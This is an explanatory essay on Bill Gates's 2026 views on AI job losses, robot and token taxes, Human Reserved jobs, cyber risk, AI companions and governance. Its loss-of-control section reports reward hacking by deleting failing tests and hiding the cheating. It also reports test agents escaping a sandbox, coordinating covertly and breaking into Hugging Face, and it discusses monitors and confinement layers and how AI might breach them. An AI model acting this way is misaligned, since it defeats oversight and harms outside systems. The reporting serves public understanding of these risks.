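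When demand does not grow enough to preserve jobs in one industry, workers can move to others. About 40 percent of American workers were in farming in 1900, compared with about 2 percent in 2000. Output per farm worker grew faster than demand for food, so most farm jobs disappeared, but families spent less of their income on food and more on things that other workers made. Some of that work was new. *New Frontiers* (Autor et al., 2024) estimates that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940.

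According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Gates told the New York Times that earlier breakthroughs had created more jobs than they eliminated. But he thinks that "analogies to the effects of past innovations are misleading", because the move out of farming took generations and the new jobs needed human thinking, which AI can now replace. He expects AI to spread across the whole economy, leaving little room for one industry to take in workers from another.

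His argument is strongest on new jobs. A tractor could not do the office work that replaced farm work, but an AI that can do most mental tasks might also do most of the new ones that people invent. The historical record cannot rule this out, because no earlier machine could learn such a wide range of tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit the "generality of human capability" for continued employment in earlier waves of automation, an advantage that people lose if AI becomes equally general.

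The claim that displaced workers would find no untouched industry is weaker for the next few years. If robots only begin to compete with people at the end of the decade, as Gates suggests, care work, repairs and much of construction will still need people until then. In the payroll data, young people's employment is already growing in occupations less exposed to AI. Changing occupations is harder for a 50-year-old paralegal with a mortgage than for a 22-year-old, and the new job may pay less, but the less exposed industries could still take in many workers if AI replaces office workers slowly enough.

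Gates also describes a vicious circle in which one company uses AI to cut its prices and forces its competitors to do the same. This competition eliminates jobs within each company, but it also lowers prices, so customers buy more or have money left to spend elsewhere. Without competition, companies could replace workers and keep all the savings as profit. The same competition is therefore part of what economists count on to create new jobs, though lower prices cannot help workers much if AI can do those jobs too.

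Even in that case, people might not run out of work. As long as there are not enough chips and robots to do everything, it makes sense to use them where they are most valuable and leave other tasks to people. But those tasks might not pay enough to support a family. Gates gives the example of someone who earns $20 an hour and loses the job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. If employers can get as many of those robots as they want, the worker can get that job back only by accepting less than half the old wage.

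## Sharing the gains through shorter hours, protected jobs and taxes

A worker who loses a $20-an-hour job to a $10-an-hour robot is worse off, but the employer or its customers save $10 for every hour the robot works. In his January letter, which Pringle reprints, Gates wrote that "in a mathematical sense" we should be able to allocate AI's new capabilities in ways that benefit everyone. He left it to politicians to find policies that "spread the wealth", but by December he was asking Congress for specific measures.

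### Why everyone could gain, and why they may not

Gates's claim is a version of the compensation principle, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks set out in 1939. If a change raises total output, the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off.

Suppose a company saves $300,000 a year by replacing ten support workers, each earning $50,000, with an AI service that costs $200,000. If the ten find new jobs at $30,000, they lose $200,000 a year between them, so the company could make up their losses and keep $100,000. But if they find no work, they lose $500,000, which is more than the company saves. The savings cover the losses in the first case because the economy gets the support service plus whatever the ten people now produce. Gates assumes that AI will let the world make "far more" goods and services, and on that assumption the gains are large enough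 to compensate the workers who lose income.

The mathematics doesn't ensure that the company pays. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the principle is unnecessary if the winners compensate the losers, since everyone has then gained, and no comfort to the losers if they don't. Trade is a discouraging precedent. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in *The China Syndrome* (2013) that when American factory workers lost their jobs to Chinese imports after 1990, government payments replaced only a small part of the income that the affected areas lost.

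According to GDN Online, the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines labour's share of income as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. In the US, it averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s, according to Scheid (2026), and fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. At the 1980s share, workers would receive 18 percent more pay from the same output.

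Workers can earn more even if they receive a smaller share of output. If output doubled while labour's share fell from 60 to 40 percent, workers as a group would earn a third more. But Fortune (2026) reports that in the second quarter, pay was flat or slightly down after inflation, while output grew by 1.7 percent with only 0.3 percent more hours and profit margins reached a record.

AI probably explains little of the long decline in workers' share of income. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune that most of the productivity gains behind it came before the AI boom, and weaker unions and globalisation have been pushing the share down for decades. Tax Foundation calculates that employees' pay and benefits made up 50.4 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter, and warns against treating all the rest as income from capital. Some of the rest is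 the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which the national accounts count as income. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, found that rental income grew by 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, compared with 68 percent for wages and salaries, and blames a housing shortage.

The figures show that higher productivity can fail to raise pay for a while even when nearly everyone has a job, but they don't show that AI is already taking income from workers. Workers who are easier to replace would have less power to demand a share of the gains.

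### Half the hours for the same pay

The letter's suggestions include a shorter work week, which would give workers their share of the gain as free time. For example, someone who produces $25 worth of output an hour and earns all of it makes $1,000 in a 40-hour week. If AI doubles output per hour, that person can produce the same amount in 20 hours, but weekly pay stays at $1,000 only if the hourly wage doubles to $50.

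If the employer also spends $100 a week on AI for each employee, the employee has to work 22 hours to cover both the AI and the old pay.

The employer must agree to pass the whole gain on to staff, and competition makes that difficult. A rival that keeps its people at 40 hours for $1,000 gets twice as much output for the same wages, so it can cut its price almost in half. If the first employer has to match that price, an hour's work is worth about $25 again and 20 hours earn about $500. The worker would be poorer unless other prices also halved, and rents and hospital bills are unlikely to fall that far. This is why shorter hours have usually come through laws or union agreements that cover a whole industry.

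Even then, the law has to match what workers can produce. In 1982, France cut the standard week from 40 hours to 39 and most workers kept their weekly pay, so each hour became more expensive but no more productive. Crépon and Kramarz (2002), in *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39*, found that between 2 and 4 percent of the workers affected lost their jobs as a result.

A four-day week is a more modest goal than a 20-hour week. Going from 40 hours to 32 without losing output requires each hour to produce 25 percent more. Demirer and colleagues measured a 30 percent increase in software releases among users of AI tools, which would be enough if the time saved went to the staff.

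Trials of the four-day week have gone well, though most were not about AI. In 2022, 61 British companies with about 2,900 employees cut hours for six months without cutting pay. *The results are in* (Lewis et al., 2023) reports that 56 of the companies kept the policy afterwards. Staff took far fewer sick days, and revenue held steady among the companies that supplied figures. Average hours fell by only about four a week because many people still did some work on the fifth day.

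*Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (Fan et al., 2025) combines trials at 141 organisations in six countries. Burnout fell and job satisfaction rose, especially among people whose hours fell further, while both changed little among staff at 12 comparison companies. But the organisations had volunteered, and many made room for the free day by cutting meetings and other wasted time. Employers can't make the same savings twice, so these results provide little evidence about the effects of going from 32 hours to 20.

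History also suggests that people take much of the gain from higher productivity as more goods rather than shorter hours. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that his generation's grandchildren would work 15 hours a week. American output per hour has roughly quadrupled since 1950, but the average worker's hours have fallen by only about a tenth.

### Human Reserved

The January letter also says that society could decide "there are some areas we don't want to use AI in", but does not name any. In August Gates called this idea Human Reserved and compared it to a nature reserve, where people could build roads but choose not to because they value the land more as it is.

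He traces the idea to his father, who died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. Professional caregivers understood what his father needed even when he could no longer say it clearly. Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* quotes Gates calling their care "irreplaceably human." He also thinks a robot should never tell someone that they have an incurable disease, even though it could. When he spoke to Axios, he added childcare and jury service.

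This argument differs from the usual reason for keeping people involved, which is that AI makes mistakes. Laws already reserve a lot of work for licensed doctors and lawyers because untrained people would do it badly. That justification no longer applies if an AI does the work better than those professionals, but Gates's argument would still apply.

Gates also wants to temporarily reserve some jobs for humans, to protect the people who hold them now. His example is a factory worker late in a career who can't realistically start another. Society might phase AI into such occupations over years or decades.

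A permanent reservation covers a task, such as breaking bad news, whoever does it, while a temporary one should cover particular workers. Protecting the whole occupation temporarily would draw young people into jobs that are going to end. American dockworkers on the West Coast won protection of this second kind in 1960. Their union accepted new cargo-handling machinery and was strong enough to demand what amounted to compensation, so employers promised not to lay off registered dockworkers and paid for early retirement.

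Jobs may not need a law to protect them permanently where customers choose and pay for the service themselves. If patients want a human therapist and can afford one, therapists will stay in business. A law matters more where somebody else pays. A care home might replace night staff with robots to save money, and a resident with dementia would struggle to object.

Gates admits he has not worked out who would decide which jobs to reserve for humans, or by what criteria. Every profession has a reason to claim that only humans can do its work, and the best organised would make that case most effectively. He expects countries to choose differently. Japan, for example, might welcome robots in elderly care because it has too few young caregivers.

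Companies might also break rules that protect jobs. New Jersey has prohibited drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, and anyone can check whether a filling station has an attendant. It is much harder to tell whether a counsellor thought of the advice or read it from a screen. Gates wants people in education and health care to use AI while they remain in charge, which would make checking harder still because an inspector would have to judge how much of the work a person did.

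Gates's question about trade applies mainly to the temporary kind of protection. A nurse's bedside conversation with a patient can't be imported, but a country that reserves factory jobs for people has to compete with goods from foreign factories that have no such rule. It could put a tariff on those goods, but customs officers can't tell by inspecting a shirt whether a person or a machine sewed it.

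Even if Gates solved these problems, most jobs would be outside the reserve. He told Axios he could imagine reserving 40 percent of jobs at first, "in a very extreme form", and could not get any higher. In a workforce of 160 million employees, that leaves 96 million without protection. Gates told GeekWire he had used Claude to explore how shorter workdays and earlier retirement could spread the remaining work. If only 40 percent of today's working hours were left and everyone shared them equally, a 40-hour week would become 16 hours, close to what Keynes predicted. But sharing the work this way would require paralegals and programmers to become carers and teachers.

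### Taxing robots and tokens

Gates first proposed a robot tax in a 2017 interview with the news site Quartz. *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers* (Morris, 2017) quotes him as saying that if a factory worker does $50,000 worth of work, the government taxes that income. He thought a robot that takes over the job should bring in a similar amount of tax. In a passage that the World Economic Forum (2017) republished, he added that governments should be willing to slow adoption somewhat while they work out how to help the communities it hurts most.

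Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the tax "protectionism against progress". The economist Robert Seamans argued that it would discourage investment and could even reduce hiring where robots help people work. In the same month, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robotics that left the tax out, and no member state has proposed one since, according to The Next Web's *How Bill Gates uses AI*.

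In August 2026 Gates proposed the robot tax again and extended it to tokens, the units of text or data that AI models process and AI companies bill for. A call centre with no robots would still pay tax on the AI that answers its customers. Pringle (2026) reports in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* that Gates wants the tax to slow the replacement of workers "a little" and to fund retraining and a stronger safety net.

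A robot tax's two aims, raising money and saving jobs, conflict. Gates has not proposed a rate, according to TechRepublic's *Bill Gates Says Some Jobs Should Be Off-Limits to AI*, but his example of a worker who costs $20 per hour and a robot that costs $10 illustrates the conflict. A 10 percent tax on the robot's cost would raise $2,000 over 2,000 hours, one-twentieth of the $40,000 in wages that the worker lost. A tax above 100 percent would save the job, but the government would collect nothing because the employer wouldn't use the robot.

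### Does US tax law favour machines?

Gates supports his proposal by pointing out that employers pay payroll taxes on wages but can usually write off a robot immediately. He leaves out that companies also deduct wages. Suppose a company can pay a worker $50,000 a year or buy a $250,000 robot that does the same job for five years. Both cost $50,000 a year before tax.

| Yearly cost to the company | Worker | Robot |
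|---|---|---|
| Wage, or one-fifth of the robot's price | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax (7.65 percent) | $3,825 | $0 |
| Saving from deducting the cost (21 percent corporate tax) | −$11,303 | −$10,500 |
| Cost after tax | $42,522 | $39,500 |

The worker costs about $3,000 a year more than the robot, all because of payroll tax. The immediate write-off, known as expensing, matters less. If the company had to spread the deduction over the robot's five years, it would wait longer for part of its tax saving. At 5 percent interest, that delay would cost it about $950 a year, offsetting about a third of the worker's disadvantage.

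Gates is right that the tax system favors machines over workers, but in this example the advantage is only about 6 percent of the wage. That can change a company's decision when a worker and a robot cost nearly the same, but not when the robot costs half as much.

The government has more at stake than the company. It collects the company's payroll tax, an equal amount from the worker, and about $3,800 in federal income tax if the worker is single and has no other income. If the worker never finds another job, the government could lose about $11,500 a year, the kind of lost revenue that worried Gates in 2017.

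Economists who have studied the whole tax system also find a bias towards automation. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) included workers' income taxes and estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5 percent, but equipment and software at about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after a 2017 reform. In their model, this gap leads companies to automate work that people could have done at a lower cost to society.

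They prefer to tax labour less and capital more, which they estimate would have raised employment by about 4 percent. They recommend a special tax on automation only if the government can't make that larger change. Their paper therefore supports Gates's complaint better than his solution. It also predates today's AI, so it can't show how strongly companies would react now.

### Etzioni's objections and Gates's concession

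Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, accepts a tax on robots that replace workers but not one on tokens. He compares a token tax to taxing typewriter keystrokes, because tokens measure effort, not the displacement of workers (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*). A scientist who has an AI check a long proof may use millions of tokens and replace nobody, while a company could eliminate a clerk's job with a small model that uses few.

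Gates partly anticipates this by saying the tax should not slow beneficial uses such as cheaper medicine and education. A tax office would then have to know what each token was for. Companies would also claim that as much of their use as possible was for medicine or education.

A robot tax has a similar problem. Summers asked in 2017 why a government should tax robots and not the kiosks that print boarding passes, which also replaced workers. When a new factory opens with robots, there are no displaced workers to count.

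Etzioni also fears that a tax on American tokens would push customers toward Chinese models. Governments could limit this by taxing AI in the customer's country, as many already do with foreign streaming services. But a company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers buys no tokens, so there is no sale to tax. A token tax would give companies another reason to switch to such models, including the ones Gates considers a biological danger.

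A bill that Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed in August tries to deal with some of these difficulties. In a *New York Times* interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, he explained that it would tax either tokens or AI revenue, whichever came to more, so that companies could not avoid the tax by redefining a token. The rate would start low and rise if AI caused significant job losses across the economy, even for a company that had replaced nobody. Casar compares relying on job training to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic", and would spend the money on creating jobs instead.

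Many economists would rather tax profits or consumption than what businesses use to make their products. If a drug company pays tax on the AI it uses to find a medicine, the tax discourages a method that may be the cheapest for society. A tax on profits leaves the company free to choose the best method. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes as the main source of revenue if AI displaces human labour, since people will still buy things even if few earn wages. They would tax AI systems later, once autonomous systems produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources.

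Gates concedes that his tax is inefficient, but argues that critics overlook what work gives people besides pay, and that with so much innovation "we'll be able to afford a little inefficiency". This trade is reasonable if AI makes the economy much richer and people value their jobs for more than the wage. But that doesn't show that a token tax is the cheapest way to keep them employed. Cutting payroll tax would also make workers more competitive, without discouraging useful AI, though the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

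The economic case for a temporary tax is better. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) modelled workers in routine jobs who are too far into their careers to switch. They found that a government should tax robots until those workers retire. This matches Gates's reasoning about the older factory worker.

### What Gates asks of Congress

Gates told Axios in August that he was talking about a bigger change to the tax system than any in his lifetime, and that politics was also more polarised than ever. He asks for less in his December letter. According to Fried, he wants lawmakers to change tax laws to favour human employment over automation. Congress could do that with a token tax, a lower payroll tax or slower write-offs for machines. Gates also asks Congress to consider reserving certain jobs for people. He writes that teaching "should be reserved for humans" (Times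 of Oman, *'The stakes could not be higher'*, 2026).

The jobs step in his seven-point plan also includes better tracking of the job market and immediate retraining, according to the summary in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026). Tracking is the easiest of these to justify. The effect on young workers showed up in private payroll records. Better official data would cost little compared with the other measures, and a tax that rises with job losses, like Casar's, could not work without such data.

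The case for retraining depends on the programme. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg, 2022) examined randomized trials of courses that prepare low-wage workers for particular industries with vacancies. The courses raised earnings by more than 10 percent, but they were small, screened their applicants, and worked because employers wanted the graduates. A government that retrains millions of people because of AI has to guess which jobs employers will still be hiring for in five years.

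Gates had said in August that retraining would not be enough. Marsano reports that in December he pointed to much larger efforts. The US government gave millions of people work during the Great Depression, paid for veterans' education after the Second World War and spent trillions of dollars during Covid. In each case Congress acted once the emergency had begun or the soldiers were about to come home. Gates wants it to prepare while unemployment is still 4 percent, which means persuading lawmakers to spend on losses that most of their voters have not yet felt.

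## Risks the letter does not name

The January letter describes only two AI dangers, a biological attack and the loss of jobs. By August, Gates had a longer list. He told GeekWire that people in AI used to name points at which the industry ought to stop and think: when AI would make it easier to build a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack, when people would become emotionally dependent on machines, when large numbers of jobs would disappear, or when developers would lose control of the technology. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said.

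The letter covers two of these five risks. Its phrase "use of AI by bad actors" is broad enough to include cyberattacks, but the letter never mentions them. It leaves out altogether emotional dependence, loss of control, and a danger that Gates added in the August essay, that AI will strengthen those who already have power.

Gates didn't say where his five thresholds lie or how anyone would know that AI had crossed one, though he complained in the same interview that the government's programme for testing AI has no clear threshold.

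### Controlling AI that is smarter than people

The letter does not mention loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' or users' intentions in ways people cannot reliably stop. This omission is strange because the letter predicts AI above human level. People control today's AI largely by checking its work and correcting it. A supervisor who can't follow the work can only judge the results, and an AI may get good results in ways the supervisor would have forbidden.

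Gates explained one reason an AI model might cheat in an October interview on the podcast Decoder, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *比尔·盖茨：AI是有史以来最危险的技术，未来20年将是人类最动荡的转型期* (2026). Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, so a model may exploit any gap its developers left in the rules. If they reward an agent for the share of tests its program passes, the agent can earn full marks by repairing the program or, more easily, by deleting the tests it fails. If the developers penalise only the cheating they notice, training may also teach the agent to hide it.

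Gates described three possible remedies. Researchers could replace reinforcement learning, learn enough about a model's inner workings to see where it goes wrong, or surround the model with ordinary software that enforces fixed rules, such as a ban on emailing strangers or taking over outside computers. He was most hopeful about the third, but admitted that nobody yet knows how to confine an AI this clever.

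Such a layer works best for actions that a program can recognise. It can check who will receive an email far more easily than whether the email is honest. The layer is also software, so an AI that is good at hacking might break through it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had hacked their way out of an environment meant to have no internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models went to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal", which was to solve a test called ExploitGym.

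METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

The incident is good evidence for the problem Gates described. OpenAI wanted the agents to do well on the test, and the agents pursued that goal in ways OpenAI had tried to rule out. The message board is also worrying, because a safeguard that works on one agent may fail when hundreds share what they learn.

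It is weaker evidence that AI systems will try to take power from people. The test measured hacking ability, and a model trying to break into computers is more likely to break out of its own environment than one drafting emails. The agents' goal also seems to have ended with the test. This is only slightly reassuring, because an agent with a narrow goal and greater abilities could still do enormous damage while pursuing it.

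According to Pringle, the August essay cites no specific example of what AI can now do, so it doesn't use this one. When the Decoder host asked Gates whether such incidents had made him speak out, he said the underlying reason was that models had become more capable in general. But he told the Times that AI escaping its creators' control was one of the milestones the industry had ignored (The Philadelphia Inquirer).

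### Low risk, for now

The best evidence against near-term alarm comes from METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right.

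But METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic also showed METR examples it withheld from the public, which made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

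The review's judgement that the risk is low is only partly reassuring, because it depends on AI being unable to do certain things that Gates predicts it will do. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, December's models can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as July's. Nobody can convert that figure into a risk of catastrophe, but a judgement based on what AI can't do needs frequent updating. The review also covered only Anthropic, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's.

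Gates told GeekWire that he used to consider losing control of AI a worry for "many years from now", but was no longer convinced. He mentioned an 11 August podcast with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt had said that developers understand less and less of what happens inside their models as the models become more capable, and that sufficiently advanced models could work against them. Gates is relying on other people's expertise here, whereas he could judge Claude Code's programming himself.

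By October he sounded a little calmer, telling Decoder that control was not necessarily an immediate risk and that the greatest near-term danger came from models with their safeguards removed. This ranking fits the evidence from 2026. Agents broke rules and entered other people's systems that year, but METR judged that they probably could not yet cause a catastrophe on their own.

### Cyberattacks

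Gates now says AI became dangerous in hacking and in biology at about the same time. *The most dangerous thing* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him telling the podcast host Ezra Klein, "We crossed the cyber threshold and we crossed the bio threshold early this year." He pointed to models that find security flaws in code that people had been checking for more than 20 years. Hacking is also profitable, as he noted on Decoder, which gives far more people a reason to try it than to start an epidemic.

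On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the spring's daily rate, though it is unclear how many of the attacks involved AI.

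The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. This is encouraging for organisations that follow good practice, but many don't, and cheaper attacks let criminals reach more of them. Suppose 2 percent of organisations have not fixed an old flaw. A criminal who has time to try 500 organisations would get into about ten. A criminal using AI agents to try 5,000 would get into about 100 with the same technique.

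Gates is more worried about flaws that nobody has fixed. In the August essay, he wrote that attackers are gaining new abilities faster than defenders can repair the weaknesses. A company that installs every update immediately is still exposed to a flaw that has no update. The NCSC's finding is based on the attacks it has seen so far, so it doesn't show how well good practice will work once criminals have models as capable as today's best. Defenders can use the same models to search their own code first, but they then have to install the repair on every affected machine, which can take years in a factory or power station that rarely shuts down.

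On 3 December, Gates said he would be "stunned" if any week in the next several years passed without "a significant cyber event that makes the news" (Bragg (2026), in *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality*). Taken literally, this is a bold forecast. If such events happen at random and average three a week, about one week in 20 will still have none. An even chance of three years without such a week would require an average of more than five events a week. But Gates didn't define "significant", and the press already reported breaches at large organisations in most weeks before AI agents existed, so the forecast could come true without AI having made anything worse.

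At the same event, he said he expects countries to rely on AI to watch for attacks and protect banks and power grids, and he called it a misconception that such systems have an "off switch". Turning them off could cut power to hospitals or leave the country without cyber defences. An effective defence against cyberattacks could therefore make loss of control harder to deal with, because people could not shut down a misbehaving AI without risking these harms. If engineers could still run the grid by hand, shutting down the AI that runs it would remain possible, but somebody would have to pay for the backup and keep practising with it.

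In his letter to Congress, Gates asks for stronger defences against cyber and biological attacks and for an early warning system that uses AI (Stan).

### Children and AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or other character in the user's life. In the August essay, Gates fears that AI companions "could stunt our kids' development and replace human relationships" (quoted in Pringle). He had to work at making friends as a child, and doubts he would have bothered if an AI companion had been available. AI companions are always available, never get angry and never push a child to do anything uncomfortable, which he thinks could make them highly addictive.

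Many teenagers already use AI companions. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), the non-profit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 72 percent had tried one and about half used one regularly. These figures are weak evidence of dependence, since a teenager may chat with a fictional character for fun and still have plenty of friends.

The evidence on dependence comes mostly from adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialize less with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether the chatbot spoke or wrote, but participants decided how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from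 it.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) provides some evidence of a benefit: people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. But this finding is compatible with Gates's fear that children will skip the harder work of getting on with each other. Testing that would mean following children with and without companions for years, and the products are too new for anyone to have done it.

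There is better evidence that companies design AI companions to keep users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 conversations in which users of popular companion apps said goodbye. In more than a third, the app answered with an emotional appeal, for instance by making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, such replies kept adults in the conversation longer.

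Gates wants Congress to set federal standards for AI companions that children use, including age checks and a ban on designs intended to replace human relationships (Fried). China already goes further than most countries. Its rules prohibit designs that foster emotional dependence and don't let minors have virtual relatives or romantic partners, according to the August essay.

Ambrose (2026), of the think tank ITIF, objects in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that lawmakers are extending age verification to chatbots even though it has been ineffective on social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could leave the United States with a patchwork of rules. A federal standard that overrode state laws could prevent this, but it would not make age checks more effective,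 and effective checks may require adults to prove their age too.

The ban on designs intended to replace human relationships would be hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to prove intent and the company can always say it meant to supplement those relationships. A ban on specific behaviour that an inspector can test for, such as pressuring a child who wants to stop talking, would be easier to enforce.

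Gates's concern about machines that imitate people extends beyond children's products. On Decoder, he agreed with Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, who worries that Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, encourages AI to act like a person. Gates added that the moral status of AI should not be a priority while people need help with lost jobs and attacks on infrastructure.

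### Surveillance and autonomous weapons

Most of Gates's warnings are about AI making people who otherwise have little power dangerous, such as a small group that designs a new pathogen. In the August essay, he adds that AI will also concentrate power among those who already have it. Autonomous weapons will let governments kill without a human taking part in the decision, and AI will make it cheaper and easier to monitor the public and manipulate its opinions.

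He gives this only a few sentences, but the argument for it is strong. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more informants for a population of about 16 million, and still could not listen to every conversation. An AI that understands speech could listen to them all. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which has ended more than one attempt to seize or keep power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this protection disappears once leaders can replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them.

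Judging by Stan's summary, none of the seven steps in the letter to Congress deals directly with surveillance or autonomous weapons. Some of Gates's other proposals could increase surveillance. A government that monitors AI models for signs of terrorism also learns a lot about what everyone else is doing with them, so the rules would have to limit what officials may see and keep.

### Why the January letter left these risks out

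Gates's letter covers only the "two big challenges in the next decade", which could explain why it omits loss of control. He has long considered the problem real but distant. In 2015, he told Reddit users that he was concerned about superintelligence, but expected it to become a worry only some decades after machines started doing many jobs. In his March 2023 essay on the age of AI, he wrote that the danger of AI running out of control was "no more urgent today than it was before" the recent advances. That July, Fortune (2023) reported that he dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity and taking over the world.

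If in January Gates still expected the problem to be more than ten years away, he had a reason to leave it off the list. The letter is consistent with that expectation, since it doesn't say when AI will exceed human ability. In that case, he had clearly changed his mind about the timing by August, when he commented to GeekWire.

The ten-year horizon can't explain why the letter omits cyberattacks, since they were already happening. Gates had warned about them in his July 2023 essay *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. Brevity is the likelier explanation, because the letter has only a few sentences on misuse, and a biological weapon was a natural example after his 2015 talk on pandemics. His remark that AI crossed the cyber threshold "early this year" doesn't explain the omission well, even if the danger became serious only after the letter came out. He dates the biological threshold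 to the same time, and he had warned about biological weapons anyway.

None of Gates's statements explains why the letter leaves out AI companions and concentrated power. He told Axios in August that the risks to human relationships, like those involving cybersecurity, biology and control, were "all like flashing either yellow or red". Axios described these risks as things people once thought were years away, which again suggests that he changed his mind about timing, though that description is Axios's rather than his.

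Gates's general view of AI has changed more than his list of risks. In 2023, Bragg notes, he compared the disruption to that of the personal computer and the internet and believed that society would adapt. He now rejects that comparison, and in September he warned that AI could cause a "billion deaths". The January letter falls between these positions, as Gates already expects challenges "very different from past innovations" but still trusts people to anticipate them in time.

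## How Gates wants AI governed

In the January letter, Gates writes that society must be "deliberate" about how AI is developed, governed and deployed, but he gives no plan for dealing with any of these dangers and names no rule or institution. Fortune noted at the time that he thought preparation for AI had been inadequate. By December he had supplied much of what was missing, first by proposing new institutions and then by listing laws for Congress to pass.

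### What a deliberate rule would have to specify

A rule about AI has to specify who decides, what threshold triggers the rule, and what happens when a company crosses it. The answers depend on which of Gates's three verbs the rule covers.

Developing AI includes everything a company does before outsiders can use the model. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a rule that applied only from release would not have covered them. The threshold at this stage could be the computing power used in training, which a company knows in advance but which is only a rough guide to danger. It could also be an ability, such as hacking, which is closer to what people fear but can be observed only once the model exists. A company that crossed the threshold might have to guard the model more closely, inform a regulator or stop training.

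Deploying AI can mean releasing a model or using it in a particular place, such as a hospital. Before a release, a regulator might ask whether the model would significantly help someone make a biological weapon, and delay the release if so. A hospital needs to know how often the model makes mistakes with patients, and a health regulator is better placed than a weapons expert to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

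Governing AI means making these rules and enforcing them. Whoever does this needs the authority to set thresholds and change them as models improve, a way to detect when a company crosses one, and penalties for companies that refuse to comply. Gates opposes leaving all of this to developers. "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented? No, thanks!" he said in August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

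### New institutions at home and abroad

In August Gates called for national institutions that could coordinate AI policy across national security, employment, education, taxation and health, Axios reported. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged reprint of his August essay, he warns leaders not to divide the problem among "bureaucratic fiefdoms". His token tax, for example, would affect jobs, the cost of developing medicines and the choice between American and Chinese models, but a finance ministry working alone might consider only the revenue.

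Gates wants a public process for governing AI that includes elected officials, teachers, health workers and community leaders. He thinks religious leaders can help with the question of what it means to be human. He doesn't think AI companies should lead the process, because some of the issues are outside their expertise and deciding them is not a company's role in a democracy. Gates doesn't say who would decide when the participants disagree.

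Gates also wants an international organisation, because countries with good institutions "will still be exposed to risks that cross borders", as the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body* quotes him. According to GeekWire, he would model it on nuclear weapons inspections, aviation rules and the ozone treaties. Microsoft's *Global governance* (2024) had already examined what AI policy could learn from civil aviation and nuclear power.

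Nuclear inspectors compare a country's records with the material it actually has. This works because enriched uranium is hard to make and easy to weigh. The closest equivalent in AI is a large data centre, which is hard to hide and needs chips that few companies can make. Inspectors could check how much computing power a site has, but they would need access to company secrets to learn what it was training. Anyone who steals a finished model can also copy it like any other file.

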